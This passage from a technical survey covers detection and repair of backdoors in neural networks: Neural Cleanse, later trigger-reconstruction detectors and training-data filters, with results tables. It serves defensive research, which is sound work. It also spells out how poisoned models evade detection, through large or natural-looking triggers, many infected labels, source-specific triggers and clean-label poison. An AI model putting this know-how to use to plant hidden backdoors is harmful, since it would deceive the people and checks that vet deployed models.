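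Wang and colleagues interpret an index above 2 as a probability of more than 95% that the label is an outlier. This assumes a normal distribution, and with only ten labels, false alarms are more common than the 95% figure implies, as explained in the section on scoring detectors.

### The 2019 experiments

Wang and colleagues trained four models with BadNets backdoors and took the two Trojaning Attack models from Liu and colleagues. They trained or obtained a clean counterpart for each. All six backdoored models had an index above 3, and all the clean ones were below 2. The poisoning rates for the BadNets models are 10% to 20% in the text, but 10% for all four in the list of training settings.

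| Model | Labels | Norm of planted trigger | Norm of reconstructed trigger | Reconstructed as share of planted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 10 | 16 | 12.00 | 75% |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 43 | 16 | 14.71 | 92% |
| YouTube Face | 1,283 | 25 | 22.79 | 91% |
| PubFig (faces) | 65 | 576 | 171.11 | 30% |
| Trojan Square (faces) | 2,622 | 3,481 | 311.24 | 9% |
| Trojan Watermark (faces) | 2,622 | 3,598 | 574.24 | 16% |

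Every reconstructed trigger in the table is smaller than the planted one, as the bound predicts. The sample run above is a slight exception if its model has the same 4-by-4 square as the table's GTSRB model, because its reconstructed norm of 16.12 is then just above the planted norm of 16.

In the BadNets models, the reconstructed trigger appeared in the same place as the white square and looked roughly similar, although some pixels were missing and many were no longer white. Wang and colleagues explain that the model may not have learned the trigger's exact shape and colour, and that the search removes pixels that aren't needed to activate the backdoor. In the Trojan models, the reconstructed trigger appeared somewhere else in the image and looked different. Those backdoors depend on strongly activating a few neurons, which many patterns can do, and the search found a compact pattern different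 from the attacker's.

Measurements inside the networks support this explanation. For each model, the researchers took the 1% of neurons in the second-to-last layer that responded most to the planted trigger, and the 1% that responded most to the reconstructed one. They divided the number of neurons that appeared in both groups by the number that appeared in at least one. The result was between 0.58 and 0.89 for the BadNets models, but only 0.10 and 0.12 for the Trojan models. This difference greatly affected the repairs.

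In addition to the true targets, Neural Cleanse wrongly flagged 23 labels in the infected YouTube Face model and one in Trojan Square. Wang and colleagues point out in their conference slides that the true target always had the smallest mask. If the 1,283 mask norms for YouTube Face followed a normal distribution, about 29 would fall below the cutoff by chance, so 23 false flags are not surprising. It is harder to explain why the clean YouTube Face model had none.

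Wang and colleagues did not consider the false flags a serious problem. They argued that the falsely flagged labels are easier to attack, and found that repairing them as well reduced accuracy by less than 1%. Their view is reasonable if the aim is a safer model, but a list of 24 labels with one correct answer is much less useful for identifying the attacker's target.

The method does not need the training data. When the researchers repeated the search with half of each test set, all the backdoored models again had an index above 3 and all the clean ones stayed below 2. For PubFig, half the test set was only 325 images, or five per person.

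#### Running time

The search is slow for models with many labels. For YouTube Face, it took an average of 14.6 seconds per label on one Nvidia Titan X graphics card, or 5.2 hours in total. A full search of a Trojan model could take up to 17 days, or more than nine minutes per label.

To save time, Wang and colleagues stopped the first search early, when the 100 labels with the smallest masks had become fairly stable. They then ran the full search on those 100 labels, and on another 100 random labels to estimate the usual spread. For YouTube Face this took 1.3 hours, 75% less time. The index hardly changed (3.92 against 3.91), and the number of false flags fell from 23 to nine.

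This shortcut is unnecessary on CIFAR-10, which has only ten labels. The sample run takes about ten minutes for 43 traffic-sign labels, or 14 seconds per label. At that speed, ten labels would take under two and a half minutes, although the networks in CIFAR-10 tests are often larger than the eight-layer traffic-sign model. The total time becomes significant when a researcher tests hundreds of models or repeats each search from several starting points.

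### Three ways to use the reconstructed trigger

Once Neural Cleanse has identified a suspicious label and reconstructed a trigger for it, the defender can filter inputs, prune neurons or retrain the model. Wang and colleagues tested all three against the attacker's original trigger, which a real defender would not have.

**Filtering inputs.** The filter measures an image's average activation over the 1% of neurons most closely associated with the reconstructed trigger, and rejects the image if that average exceeds a threshold the defender has set using clean images. When it rejected 5% of clean images, the filter missed fewer than 1.63% of triggered images in each of the BadNets models. It missed 4.3% in one Trojan model and 28.5% in the other, where the planted and reconstructed triggers mostly activate different neurons. Rejecting 5% of clean images is a substantial loss, equal to 500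 images on the CIFAR-10 test set. The filter also leaves the backdoor in the model.

**Pruning neurons.** The defender ranks neurons by how much more strongly they respond to images with the reconstructed trigger than to clean images, then sets their outputs to zero, starting with the highest-ranked, until the reconstructed trigger no longer works. In the traffic-sign model, pruning 30% of the second-to-last layer cut the ASR to nearly zero and lowered clean accuracy by 5.06 percentage points. The top 1% of neurons were enough to activate the backdoor, but removing only those left many others that could also activate it.

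The results depended on which layer was pruned. In the YouTube Face model, the second-to-last layer has only 160 neurons, and pruning it until the ASR fell to 1.6% lowered clean accuracy from 97.55% to 81.4%. Pruning the last convolutional layer instead brought the ASR below 1% in all four BadNets models, while lowering accuracy by less than 0.8% and removing at most 8% of the neurons.

On Trojan Square, pruning 30% of the neurons reduced the success rate of the reconstructed trigger to 10.1%, but the attacker's trigger still worked 87.3% of the time. A defender who had only the reconstructed trigger might conclude that the repair had largely succeeded. An evaluation of a repair therefore has to measure ASR with the attacker's trigger.

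**Unlearning.** The defender takes a sample of clean training images, adds the reconstructed trigger to some of them and keeps the correct labels. Further training on this mixture teaches the model to ignore the trigger. Wang and colleagues used 10% of the training data, or all of it for the small PubFig dataset, added the trigger to a fifth of the sample, and trained for one pass. On CIFAR-10, the same proportions would give 5,000 images, 1,000 with the trigger.

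The table gives percentages before and after unlearning. The last column is a control, in which the model received the same extra training but only on clean images.

| Model | Clean accuracy, before → after | ASR, before → after | ASR after clean images only |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98.54 → 97.69 | 99.90 → 0.57 | 93.37 |
| GTSRB | 96.51 → 92.91 | 97.40 → 0.14 | 95.69 |
| YouTube Face | 97.50 → 97.90 | 97.20 → 6.70 | 95.10 |
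| PubFig | 95.69 → 97.38 | 97.03 → 6.09 | 93.30 |
| Trojan Square | 70.80 → 79.20 | 99.90 → 3.70 | 10.91 |
| Trojan Watermark | 71.40 → 78.80 | 97.60 → 0.00 | 0.00 |

For the BadNets models, extra training on clean images alone left the ASR above 93%, while adding the reconstructed trigger brought it below 7%. Clean images alone removed the Trojan Watermark backdoor completely and accounted for most of the drop in ASR for Trojan Square. The control column is therefore needed to avoid crediting Neural Cleanse with repairs that ordinary training could have made.

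Accuracy on traffic signs fell by 3.6 percentage points, the largest loss in the table. In the control, training on clean images alone lowered accuracy slightly further, to 92.02%, so the reconstructed trigger probably did not cause the loss.

When Wang and colleagues used the attacker's own trigger for unlearning, the ASR fell to 0% for YouTube Face and 1.41% for PubFig, compared with 6.70% and 6.09% with the reconstructed trigger. Imperfect reconstruction therefore accounts for a few percentage points of the remaining ASR. They did not report robust accuracy, so it isn't clear how many triggered images the model classified correctly after unlearning.

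Neural Cleanse rates unlearning as the best of the three repairs. It takes more computation than pruning, but one to two orders of magnitude less than training a model from scratch.

### Where detection breaks down

Wang and colleagues tested several ways an attacker might evade Neural Cleanse. Changing the pattern inside the patch did not work. When they gave each pixel of the square a random colour, the method still detected the backdoor in all four BadNets models, and unlearning reduced the ASR to below 4.2%. Triangles and checkerboards also failed to evade it. Four other changes were harder for the method to handle.

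Neural Cleanse enlarged the white-square trigger on traffic signs from 4 by 4 to 16 by 16 pixels. The reconstructed trigger grew with it, and beyond 14 by 14 the anomaly index fell below 2. A 14-by-14 square covers 19% of the image (196 of 1,024 pixels).

The largest trigger that could be detected covered 18% of the image for digits but 39% for YouTube Face. The researchers attribute this difference mainly to the masks of the clean labels. With more labels, they argue, it takes a larger change to make the model assign every image to any one of them, so a planted trigger can be larger and still stand out. Image size and network design also differ between the datasets, so the 18% for ten digits can't be taken as the limit for the ten classes of CIFAR-10. But the limit may well be lower for ten-class models than for the 43-class traffic-sign model.

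Neural Cleanse can miss triggers that are ordinary objects if they are large enough. Yao tested six face-recognition models whose triggers were worn on the face, such as sunglasses, a bandana and stickers. Neural Cleanse detected only the outline of a tattoo, the smallest change of the six. Reflections, such as those in a window, can also look natural but have a large norm. *Pick your Poison* notes that the index may then miss the backdoor even if the search reconstructs the trigger.

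**Many infected labels.** An attacker can plant a separate trigger for each of several labels. On traffic signs, detection became very difficult when more than 8 of the 43 labels were infected. Neural Cleanse could handle at most 3 infected labels out of 10 for digits, 24 out of 65 for PubFig and 375 out of 1,283 for YouTube Face.

The search still reconstructed the triggers correctly, but the anomaly index relies on most labels being clean. Suppose a ten-class model has one infected label with a mask norm of 15 and nine clean labels with norms of 52, 56, 60, 63, 66, 68, 71, 75 and 80. The median is 64.5, the scaled deviation is 11.1, and the infected label has an index of 4.5. If the attacker also infects the four labels with the smallest clean masks, and their norms fall to 13, 14, 16 and 17, the median drops to 41.5 and the scaled deviation rises to 40.0. The smallest mask then has an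 index of only 0.7, so the model passes even though half its labels have tiny triggers.

A person looking at the ten norms would immediately notice the gap between 17 and 66. Wang and colleagues recommend inspecting the reconstructed triggers by eye in such cases, or repairing every label. When they infected all 43 traffic-sign labels and then unlearned all the reconstructed triggers, the average ASR fell to 2.83%.

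The Neural Cleanse paper tests a traffic-sign model with nine white-square triggers, all with the same target label but in different positions. Each had an ASR above 90%. One round of detection and unlearning removed only one trigger, but three rounds reduced the ASR of all nine to below 5%. Someone who tests a repaired model with a single trigger could easily miss any others that remain.

Later methods that use trigger inversion still have this difficulty. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), on a US government research programme, lists multiple triggers for one label among the weaknesses of trigger inversion, along with the computation the search requires and the need for careful tuning. Trigger inversion still gave acceptable results in more than half of the programme's test rounds.

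The bound does not apply to triggers that work on only some classes. A trigger that turns trucks into birds but has no effect on frogs does not send every image to "bird", so Neural Cleanse would have to find a larger pattern that works on all the classes. "Bird" might then look like any other label.

Wang and colleagues suggest searching separately for each pair of source and target labels, using only images from the source class. In a test with one infected pair of digits, this version detected the backdoor and repaired the model. For CIFAR-10, it requires 90 searches instead of ten. They also suggest reducing the extra computation by testing groups of labels, but leave the details to future work. One successful test on digits is weak evidence that this version works, particularly against attacks like the one by Yang and colleagues, which train the model to ignore the trigger on images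 from other classes.

### Applying the bound to a blended trigger

At an opacity of 0.2, the Blended trigger on CIFAR-10 has a norm of 204.8, more than the 196 of the largest white square that Neural Cleanse detected on traffic-sign images of the same size. The 204.8 is only an upper bound on the norm of the smallest working trigger, and many clean labels may also have masks below it, so the bound gives no reason to expect the target label to be an outlier.

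The bound can stop being useful much earlier. In the sample run, the cutoff was about 38, so the bound guarantees a flag only for opaque squares up to 6 by 6 pixels, or for a full-image blend with an opacity below 0.037. Yet the method detected squares up to 14 by 14 pixels on the same kind of images. Either the search found triggers much smaller than the planted ones, or the clean labels in those models needed larger masks than in the sample run.

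The search may find a much smaller trigger for a blended backdoor too. It can use any opacity, and a small, opaque piece of the blended picture might activate the backdoor just as well as a faint copy of the whole. This is plausible because Chen and colleagues found that triggers learned at low opacity worked better when they were more opaque at test time. *CLIP-Inspector* (2026) provides some evidence from CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text. For the target label of a Blended backdoor, Neural Cleanse reconstructed a mask with a norm of about 575, even though the blend covers the whole image. The masks for three other attacks had norms between 2,861 and 4,896.

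Other full-image triggers evade detection. A faint pattern in *Checkerboard* (2026) gave an index of only 0.96 on CIFAR-10. A researcher can't tell from the planted norm alone whether Neural Cleanse will detect a particular blend, and so has to run the search and report the reconstructed norms for all ten labels along with the index.

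## Later detectors that reconstruct triggers

Neural Cleanse needs clean images and the model's weights, repeats its search for every label, and assumes that one mask and one pattern can represent the trigger. Later detectors avoid one or more of these limitations. Most do better than Neural Cleanse on the attacks that prompted them, but several do worse on plain BadNets.

### Searching without clean images or gradients

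*DeepInspect* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2019) generates substitute images from the model itself. For each label, it adjusts the pixels of an input until the model confidently assigns the input to that label. It then trains one generator $G$ for all the labels. $G$ is a network that takes random noise $z$ and a label $t$ and produces a trigger, which is added to an image $x$. The training loss rises if the model does not assign $x + G(z,t)$ to $t$, or if the trigger is larger than a set limit. As in Neural Cleanse, a label is suspicious if its trigger is unusually small, but DeepInspect calculates the deviation only from triggers below the median size.

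The DeepInspect tests used poisoning rates of about 10%. The trigger was a 4-by-4 white square for handwritten digits and traffic signs, and a larger one for each of three bigger models. DeepInspect flagged all five backdoored models and none of their clean counterparts. The tests did not include CIFAR-10.

Chen, Fu and colleagues also ran Neural Cleanse on the same generated images. On traffic signs, it missed white squares of 2 by 2, 12 by 12 and 16 by 16 pixels, while DeepInspect missed none. In its original paper, Neural Cleanse detected squares up to 14 by 14 using real images, so the generated images probably put it at a disadvantage. With real images, the two methods performed about equally well. DeepInspect was 9.7 times as fast on a face model with 2,622 labels, but Neural Cleanse was 1.7 times as fast on a digit model with ten. CIFAR-10 also has ten labels, so DeepInspect is unlikely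 to save time there.

Chen, Fu and colleagues call DeepInspect a black-box method because it relies on the model's confidence scores. However, training a generator through a fixed model normally requires gradients, and an online service that returns only scores does not provide them.

*DeBackdoor* (2025) searches for triggers without using gradients. It uses simulated annealing, which makes random changes to a candidate trigger and keeps those that help, but sometimes keeps a worse candidate because this helps it escape poor solutions. The user chooses a template for the kind of trigger to look for, and flags the model if the trigger found for any label has a success score above a threshold, typically 0.90. DeBackdoor outperformed the detectors it was compared with in an evaluation covering eight attacks, five network designs and five datasets.

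DeBackdoor may miss a backdoor even with the right template. *Checkerboard* tested it on a faint pattern added to the whole image, using a template for that kind of trigger. For the true target label on CIFAR-10, the best trigger DeBackdoor found had a success score of only 7%, so the model passed as clean.

### Starting from suspicious neurons

ABS (artificial brain stimulation, 2019) changes the output of individual neurons and checks whether this pushes different images towards one label. It then tries to reconstruct a trigger that activates the suspicious neuron. If the trigger has a high success rate, this confirms the suspicion. The second step matters because a neuron can strongly favour a label for ordinary reasons. For example, a neuron that responds to wings may raise the score for "bird".

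According to *BadBone* (2026), the public version of ABS works only on CIFAR-10 and comes with 50 images to start from.

### FeatureRE: a fixed pattern in the features

WaNet's warp and the input-aware attack change each picture differently, so there is no single pattern of pixels to reconstruct. In *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers*, Wang, Mei and colleagues (2022) trained CIFAR-10 models with six attacks and found that triggered images produced similar values in a small group of neurons in the last convolutional layer, however different the images looked. Their detector, FeatureRE, searches for this group of neurons.

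Let $A$ be the part of the model that turns a picture into features, and $B$ the part that turns features into a label. FeatureRE looks for a mask $m$ over the features and a network $F$ that adds the trigger to a picture. Because $F$ is a network rather than a fixed pattern, it can warp or recolour each picture differently. The search solves

$$\min_{F,m}\; \ell\bigl(y_t,\, B((1-m)\odot a + m\odot \tau)\bigr), \qquad \tau = \operatorname{mean}\bigl(m \odot A(F(X))\bigr),$$

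where $a$ is the features of a clean image, $X$ is the set of clean images and $\odot$ means multiplication element by element. This is Neural Cleanse's stamping formula applied to features instead of pixels, with $\tau$ as the pattern. There are three constraints. $F$ may change the pictures only slightly, the masked features must have similar values across triggered pictures, and the mask may cover at most 5% of the features.

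For each label under test, the program works as follows:

1. Apply $F$ to a batch of clean images and average their masked features to get $\tau$.
2. Adjust $F$ to lower the loss, with a penalty if it breaks either of the first two constraints.
3. Adjust $m$ in the same way, with a penalty if the mask is too large.
4. After the last round, paste $\tau$ into the features of clean images and flag the label if more than 80% of them receive it.

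FeatureRE uses a fixed cutoff rather than comparing labels with one another, so several infected labels can't hide each other as they can in Neural Cleanse. In a test where the trigger made models classify each class as the next one, FeatureRE detected nine of ten backdoored models.

For each main attack, Wang, Mei and colleagues trained 20 backdoored and 20 clean ResNet-18 models on CIFAR-10, and gave the detector, FeatureRE, ten clean images per class. FeatureRE found all 20 models backdoored with BadNets, 18 with a colour-filter trigger, 18 with WaNet and 19 with the input-aware attack. It wrongly flagged one of the 20 clean models. ABS flagged no clean models, but found only 18, 13, 11 and 3 of the backdoored ones, listed in the same order. The main text doesn't give the poisoning rates or the size of the BadNets patch, and it has no results for Neural Cleanse.

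### UNICORN and BTI-DBF

A year later, the same group generalised the idea in *UNICORN* (Wang, Mei and colleagues, 2023). They argue that detectors fail on unfamiliar triggers because each one assumes that the attacker designed the trigger in a particular space, such as pixels or features. UNICORN searches for a reversible transformation as well as a mask and pattern. It converts the picture into another representation, applies the mask and pattern there, and converts the result back. Without the transformation, this would be much like the Neural Cleanse search.

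This freedom also makes it easier to find a "trigger" in a clean model. In *BAN*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2024) found that UNICORN's default settings flagged every model they tried, including clean ones, so they had to adjust its constraints.

BTI-DBF (2024) avoids a separate search for each label by first identifying the features the model needs for ordinary classification. Its first step looks for a feature mask $m$ that solves

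$$\min_m\; \ell\bigl(y, B(A(x)\odot m)\bigr) - \ell\bigl(y, B(A(x)\odot(1-m))\bigr).$$

The masked features should give the correct label $y$, and the remaining ones should not. BTI-DBF then trains a generator to change the remaining features as much as possible while keeping the ordinary (masked) ones unchanged. The label that most of the altered images receive is the suspected target. Some label is always the most common, so Yang and colleagues had to add a cutoff before BTI-DBF could classify any model as clean.

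Xu and colleagues found a flaw in the first step. Its formula doesn't limit the mask's size, so the mask tends to grow until it includes every feature. The remainder is then empty and fails to give the correct label. In one example, the mask covered 8,189 of a possible 8,192, and the loss on the remainder was 2.30 (ln 10), the loss from guessing evenly among ten labels. The original BTI-DBF detected only 5 of 20 BadNets models and none of 20 Blended ones. Adding a penalty on the mask's size raised these numbers to 18 and 20.

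### BAN: noise on the neurons

Xu and colleagues designed BAN to be faster and to depend less on backdoors that stand out clearly in the features. It first changes the model's weights $w$ and biases $b$ so that the model makes as many mistakes as possible on clean images:

$$\max_{\delta,\xi}\; \ell\bigl(y,\, f(x;\,(1+\delta)\odot w,\,(1+\xi)\odot b)\bigr).$$

On CIFAR-10, the limit on the noise terms $\delta$ and $\xi$ is 0.3, so a weight can change by up to 30%. The resulting mistakes are spread over many labels in a clean model, but in a backdoored model the noise tends to activate the backdoor, so many of the mistakes go to the target label.

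The results vary between runs, so BAN adds a second step. It computes the BTI-DBF mask with the size penalty $\lambda_1|m|$ and removes the ordinary features. The noisy model then classifies the images from the remaining features, and BAN flags the model if one label receives a large share of the images. In a small four-layer network, 3,607 of 5,000 images went to the target label of a BadNets backdoor, compared with 419 in the clean network. BAN identifies a target label but does not produce a trigger that a person could look at.

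The mask's size is sensitive to the penalty weight $\lambda_1$. In one CIFAR-10 example, the mask's norm fell from 7,898 at $\lambda_1 = 0.7$ to 597 at 0.8. The chosen value of 0.75 is in the middle of this drop, so a user with a different network should check the mask's size before trusting the result.

### How they compare with Neural Cleanse

Xu and colleagues trained 20 ResNet-18 models on CIFAR-10 for each row of the table below. BTI-DBF had 5% of the training set to work with, and every other detector had 1%, or 500 images. Each number is how many models the detector flagged, so the ideal is 0 in the first row and 20 in the others. The Bpp attack slightly reduces the number of colours in the picture.

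| Attack | Trigger and poisoning rate | Neural Cleanse | FeatureRE | UNICORN | BTI-DBF with penalty | BAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No trigger, 0% | 0 | 2 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| BadNets | 3-by-3 patch, 5% | 20 | 14 | 18 | 18 | 20 |
| Blended | Noise at opacity 0.2, 5% | 20 | 20 | 19 | 20 | 18 |
| WaNet | Warp, attack's default rate | 11 | 15 | 20 | 18 | 20 |
| Input-aware | Varies by image, attack's default rate | 0 | 15 | 11 | 20 | 20 |
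| Bpp | Fewer colours, attack's default rate | 0 | 12 | 17 | 20 | 20 |

Neural Cleanse detected all 20 Blended models, even though the planted trigger has a norm of 204.8. The search must have found a much smaller trigger than the attacker's, at least for this noise pattern at a 5% poisoning rate.

Averaged over all six rows and three network designs, BAN classified 97.2% of the models correctly and Neural Cleanse 60.6%. But half the rows are attacks that don't use a fixed pattern. On the clean, BadNets and Blended models alone, Neural Cleanse scores 97.2% and BAN 96.7%. BAN's advantage comes entirely from the three attacks without a fixed pattern, so how much it matters depends on whether the defender expects them.

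FeatureRE scored 14 out of 20 on BadNets, well below the 20 out of 20 in its own paper. Xu and colleagues say its default settings did not work even on BadNets, so they loosened its constraints. They attribute the remaining weakness to BadNets having a weaker effect on the late features than WaNet or the input-aware attack. Either the new settings or this weaker effect could explain the gap.

On CIFAR-10, BAN took 56 seconds per ResNet-18 model, compared with 77 for BTI-DBF and 298 for FeatureRE. It was also faster than Neural Cleanse. On DenseNet-121, a deeper network, BAN took 134 seconds and FeatureRE took 6,054. At those rates, checking 100 DenseNet-121 models would take less than four hours with BAN and about a week with FeatureRE.

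Both papers also test repairs. FeatureRE reverses the sign of the masked features, which cut the ASR of WaNet from 98.2% to 0.04% in the FeatureRE paper. When Xu and colleagues tried this on BadNets with a 3-by-3 patch and 5% poisoning, the ASR stayed above 99%. BAN's repair trains the model to classify clean images correctly despite the neuron noise. It cut the ASR on BadNets from 99.4% to 2.0% but lowered clean accuracy from 93.4% to 92.1%.

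### Class Subspace Orthogonalization

A label can also look suspicious because its class is easy to recognise, as with the reconstructed "airplane" trigger that looked like an airplane. Such a label may need only a small trigger in a clean model, and in a backdoored model it may keep the real target from standing out. The problem is worse at low poisoning rates, when the backdoor may be weaker.

Yang and colleagues therefore discourage the search from using a class's ordinary features. With ten clean images per class, they learn a mask $v_t$ that marks the features typical of class $t$. For a triggered image $x'$, they calculate

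$$C_t(x') = \operatorname{mean}_{x \in D_t}\, \max\bigl(0,\; \cos(A(x'),\, v_t \odot A(x))\bigr),$$

where $D_t$ is the set of clean images of class $t$ and $\cos$ is the cosine similarity, which is 1 for features that point in the same direction and 0 for unrelated ones. They add this penalty to the loss of an existing detector, with a weight of 0.01 for Neural Cleanse. A trigger that works by drawing a faint airplane now incurs a penalty, while an arbitrary white square incurs much less.

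They also added the penalty to MMBD, a detector that needs no clean images and doesn't reconstruct a trigger. MMBD searches for an input that gives one label the largest possible lead over all the others, and treats an unusually large lead as a sign of a backdoor.

Yang and colleagues deliberately used poisoning rates near the lowest at which each attack still worked. They ran each detector five times on ten models per attack, and counted a detection only if the detector also named the right target label. The table gives the percentage of correct results on CIFAR-10. CSO refers to the added penalty.

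| Attack and trigger | Poisoning rate | Neural Cleanse | with CSO | MMBD | with CSO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 72 | 70 | 86 | 96 |
| BadNets, 3-by-3 patch | 0.1% | 90 | 100 | 82 | 92 |
| "Blend", 3-by-3 patch at opacity 0.2 | 5% | 82 | 100 | 98 | 100 |
| WaNet, warp | 5% | 26 | 54 | 90 | 88 |
| Input-aware, varies by image | 5% | 44 | 74 | 76 | 84 |
| Label-consistent, distortion up to 8 | 5% | 0 | 4 | 30 | 76 |
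| Bpp, fewer colours | 1% | 0 | 18 | 0 | 36 |
| BadNets patch, one source class | 0.1% | 94 | 90 | 66 | 96 |
| Same, with mixed labels | 0.1% + 0.1% | 48 | 66 | 40 | 70 |

The penalty helps in most rows, but both versions of Neural Cleanse still wrongly flagged clean models in more than a quarter of the runs. The last row shows the mixed attack described earlier, whose extra 50 correctly labelled images with the trigger (0.1% of the training set) roughly halved Neural Cleanse's detection rate.

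The trigger in the "Blend" row is a faint patch with a mask norm of 1.8, about a hundredth of the full-image trigger's norm, so the row has little in common with the Blended row in the BAN table.

Detection also improves at higher poisoning rates. At 10%, MMBD with the penalty found 96% of WaNet and input-aware backdoors, 100% of label-consistent ones and 88% of Bpp. Attackers who know which detector they face can often evade it better than these standard attacks do, so the rates in this section are not guarantees.

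Work in 2026 has mostly applied trigger reconstruction to other kinds of model. *CSO-LLM* (2026) applies the same penalty to language models, including versions of Qwen3 and Flan-T5. *CLIP-Inspector* reconstructs triggers for adapted versions of CLIP, using images from outside the model's usual data. In its tests, Neural Cleanse produced triggers with success rates above 99% for both clean and backdoored models, so a high success rate alone is weak evidence of a backdoor.

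### Natural Trojans

Some of the triggers that a detector finds in a clean model work. *Training with More Confidence* (Wang, Ding and colleagues, 2022) describes natural Trojans, which arise when a model trained normally on clean data learns to treat some pattern as very strong evidence for one label. ABS had already found one in a clean CIFAR-10 model. In tests on CIFAR-10 models trained without poisoned images, natural triggers had an average ASR of 87.6% on the NiN architecture and 71.9% on VGG16. The triggers covered 2% to 12% of the image, or about 20 to 123 pixels.

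Natural Trojans may be very common. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) reports at least one in each of 56 normally trained models, and many of the triggers were smaller than those attackers usually plant. But Xu, Ersoy and colleagues (2023), in *Universal Soldier*, found that it takes a smaller universal perturbation to mislead a backdoored model than a clean one. They based a detector on this difference and tested it on 240 models. Both findings can be true if the difference holds on average but has many exceptions, each of which can cause a detector to make a mistake.

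Detectors with a fixed cutoff for success are particularly prone to flagging clean models, because a natural trigger can pass the cutoff as easily as a planted one. Neural Cleanse is less prone to this because it compares trigger sizes across labels, but it will still flag a clean model if one label has a much smaller natural trigger than the rest.

The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* counts a detected natural vulnerability as a false positive, because nobody tampered with the model. This distinction matters to a customer who is about to accuse a supplier of planting a backdoor. If almost every clean model has a natural Trojan, a detector that reports them all doesn't help a customer decide which models to reject. Counting those reports as correct would give a near-perfect score to a program that flags every model.

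A natural trigger found in a clean model is arguably not a false alarm, because an attacker can use it no matter how it got there. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* assumes an attacker who has a copy of the clean model and a few sample images, and who searches for a trigger much as a defender would. Wang, Ding and colleagues developed a training method that reduces this weakness by resetting neurons suspected of carrying a Trojan and discarding the images that activate them most unusually. It cut the average ASR of natural triggers from 87.6% to 34.2% on NiN and from 71.9% to 37.5% on VGG16. Clean accuracy fell by about four percentage points on NiN and nine on VGG16.

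In a test of whether a detector can recognise tampering, a flagged clean model should count as a false alarm, even if the reconstructed trigger works. A working trigger is still a good reason to repair the model before using it, so the tester can try the trigger on fresh images and report its size and ASR. A small trigger that works on 90% of those images reveals a real weakness, while one that works on 20% probably means the search failed.

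## Defences that inspect training data, inputs or neurons

Tables that include Neural Cleanse often also list defences that don't reconstruct a trigger. Some search the training set for poisoned images, some reject triggered inputs while the model is in use, and others repair the model or change how it is trained. Two of the best known, Activation Clustering and Fine-Pruning, have no CIFAR-10 results in their original papers, so their CIFAR-10 figures come from other researchers' implementations.

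### Searching the training data

**Spectral Signatures**, the method of Tran and colleagues, uses a model trained on the suspect data to find the poisoned images in it. If an attacker labels triggered planes as birds, the model's later layers respond strongly to the trigger, which separates those planes from the real birds. For each label, the defender does the following:

1. Compute the features $R(x_i)$ of every training image with that label, and subtract their mean $\hat R$.
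2. Find the direction $v$ in which these features vary most (the top singular vector).
3. Give each image the score $\tau_i = \bigl((R(x_i) - \hat R)\cdot v\bigr)^2$.
4. Remove the highest-scoring images, 1.5 times as many as the attacker is assumed to have poisoned.

The defender then trains a new model from scratch on what is left.

The method relies on $v$ pointing from the clean images towards the poisoned ones. Let $q$ be the poisoned share of the class and $\Delta$ the difference between the mean features of the two groups. The covariance of the whole class is

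$$\Sigma = (1-q)\,\Sigma_{\text{clean}} + q\,\Sigma_{\text{poison}} + q(1-q)\,\Delta\Delta^{\top}.$$

The last term must outweigh the ordinary variation in the first two. Tran and colleagues prove that $\|\Delta\|^2 \ge 6\sigma^2/q$ is enough, where $\sigma^2$ is an upper limit on the variance within each group in any direction. This condition requires the means to be about 11$\sigma$ apart when 5% of the class is poisoned, and about 24$\sigma$ apart when 1% is. The constant 6 is loose, but poisoned images do have to lie further from the clean ones when there are fewer of them. The proof also requires $q$ to be below one half, so it does not cover a 10% dirty-label attack on CIFAR-10, where about half the target class is poison.

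The original CIFAR-10 tests used small marks as triggers and 250 or 500 poisoned images (about 0.5% or 1% of the training set). The filter usually removed all or nearly all of the poisoned images. In the worst ResNet run, 57 of 250 remained, but retraining still reduced the ASR from 74.2% to 2.0%. Another retrained model had an ASR of 8.3%, but this doesn't indicate a partial failure, because a clean model gave the target label to 8.0% of the same triggered images.

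The filter also discards many clean images. If the defender allows for 250 poisoned images per class, the filter removes 375 from each of the ten classes, or 3,750 in total, and at least 3,500 of those are clean. The retrained CIFAR-10 models still had a clean accuracy of 92% to 93%.

Clean-label poison can be much harder to separate from clean images. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) tested Spectral Signatures on a class that was known to be poisoned and contained 100 poisoned images. With 135 images flagged, the method found none of the poison for most pairs of source and target classes, and about half for one pair. It is still in use, and *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) adapts it to models that process computer code.

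**Activation Clustering** uses the same kind of features but splits each class into two groups. In *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018) take the last hidden layer's outputs for every training image and sort them by label. They reduce each image's outputs to ten numbers with independent component analysis, then run 2-means clustering on each class to group the images around two centres.

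2-means always returns two clusters, even for a clean class, so the defender still has to decide whether one of them is poison. The paper offers three tests:

- **Reclassification.** Train a new model without the suspect cluster and use it to classify the images in that cluster. Divide the number that receive their given label by the number that receive the most common other label. A ratio below 1 indicates poison.
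- **Relative size.** Clean classes split fairly evenly, at worst 70 to 30, while a class with 15% poison usually splits 85 to 15.
- **Silhouette score.** This measures how well two clusters fit the data. Clean classes scored 0.11 or less and most poisoned ones 0.13 or more, but two poisoned classes scored only 0.09 and 0.10.

Chen, Carvalho and colleagues recommend reclassification, which also reveals the source class. Reclassification relies on the poisoned samples having wrong labels, so a cluster of clean-label poison will probably pass. The size test fails when half the class is poison, because a clean class is also expected to split evenly.

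With 10% of each class poisoned, the clustering separated poisoned from clean handwritten digits with 99.97% accuracy. Clustering the raw pixels instead was 58.6% accurate. The method also worked without error on American traffic signs with a Post-it trigger and on film reviews with the signature "travelerthehorse" as the trigger.

Results on CIFAR-10 are less favourable. In *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, Li, Koren and colleagues (2021) poisoned 10% of the training set and used Activation Clustering and Spectral Signatures to pick out the most suspicious 1% of images. Both methods did well on BadNets and a Trojan watermark, but poorly on Blended, SIG, label-consistent and input-aware attacks. Li, Koren and colleagues blame triggers that cover the whole image, but the high poisoning rate may also account for some of the failures. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and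 Possible Defences* (2021) describes a difficulty with very small triggers too, since a single-pixel trigger on CIFAR-10 can leave poisoned and clean features poorly separated.

### Checking each input

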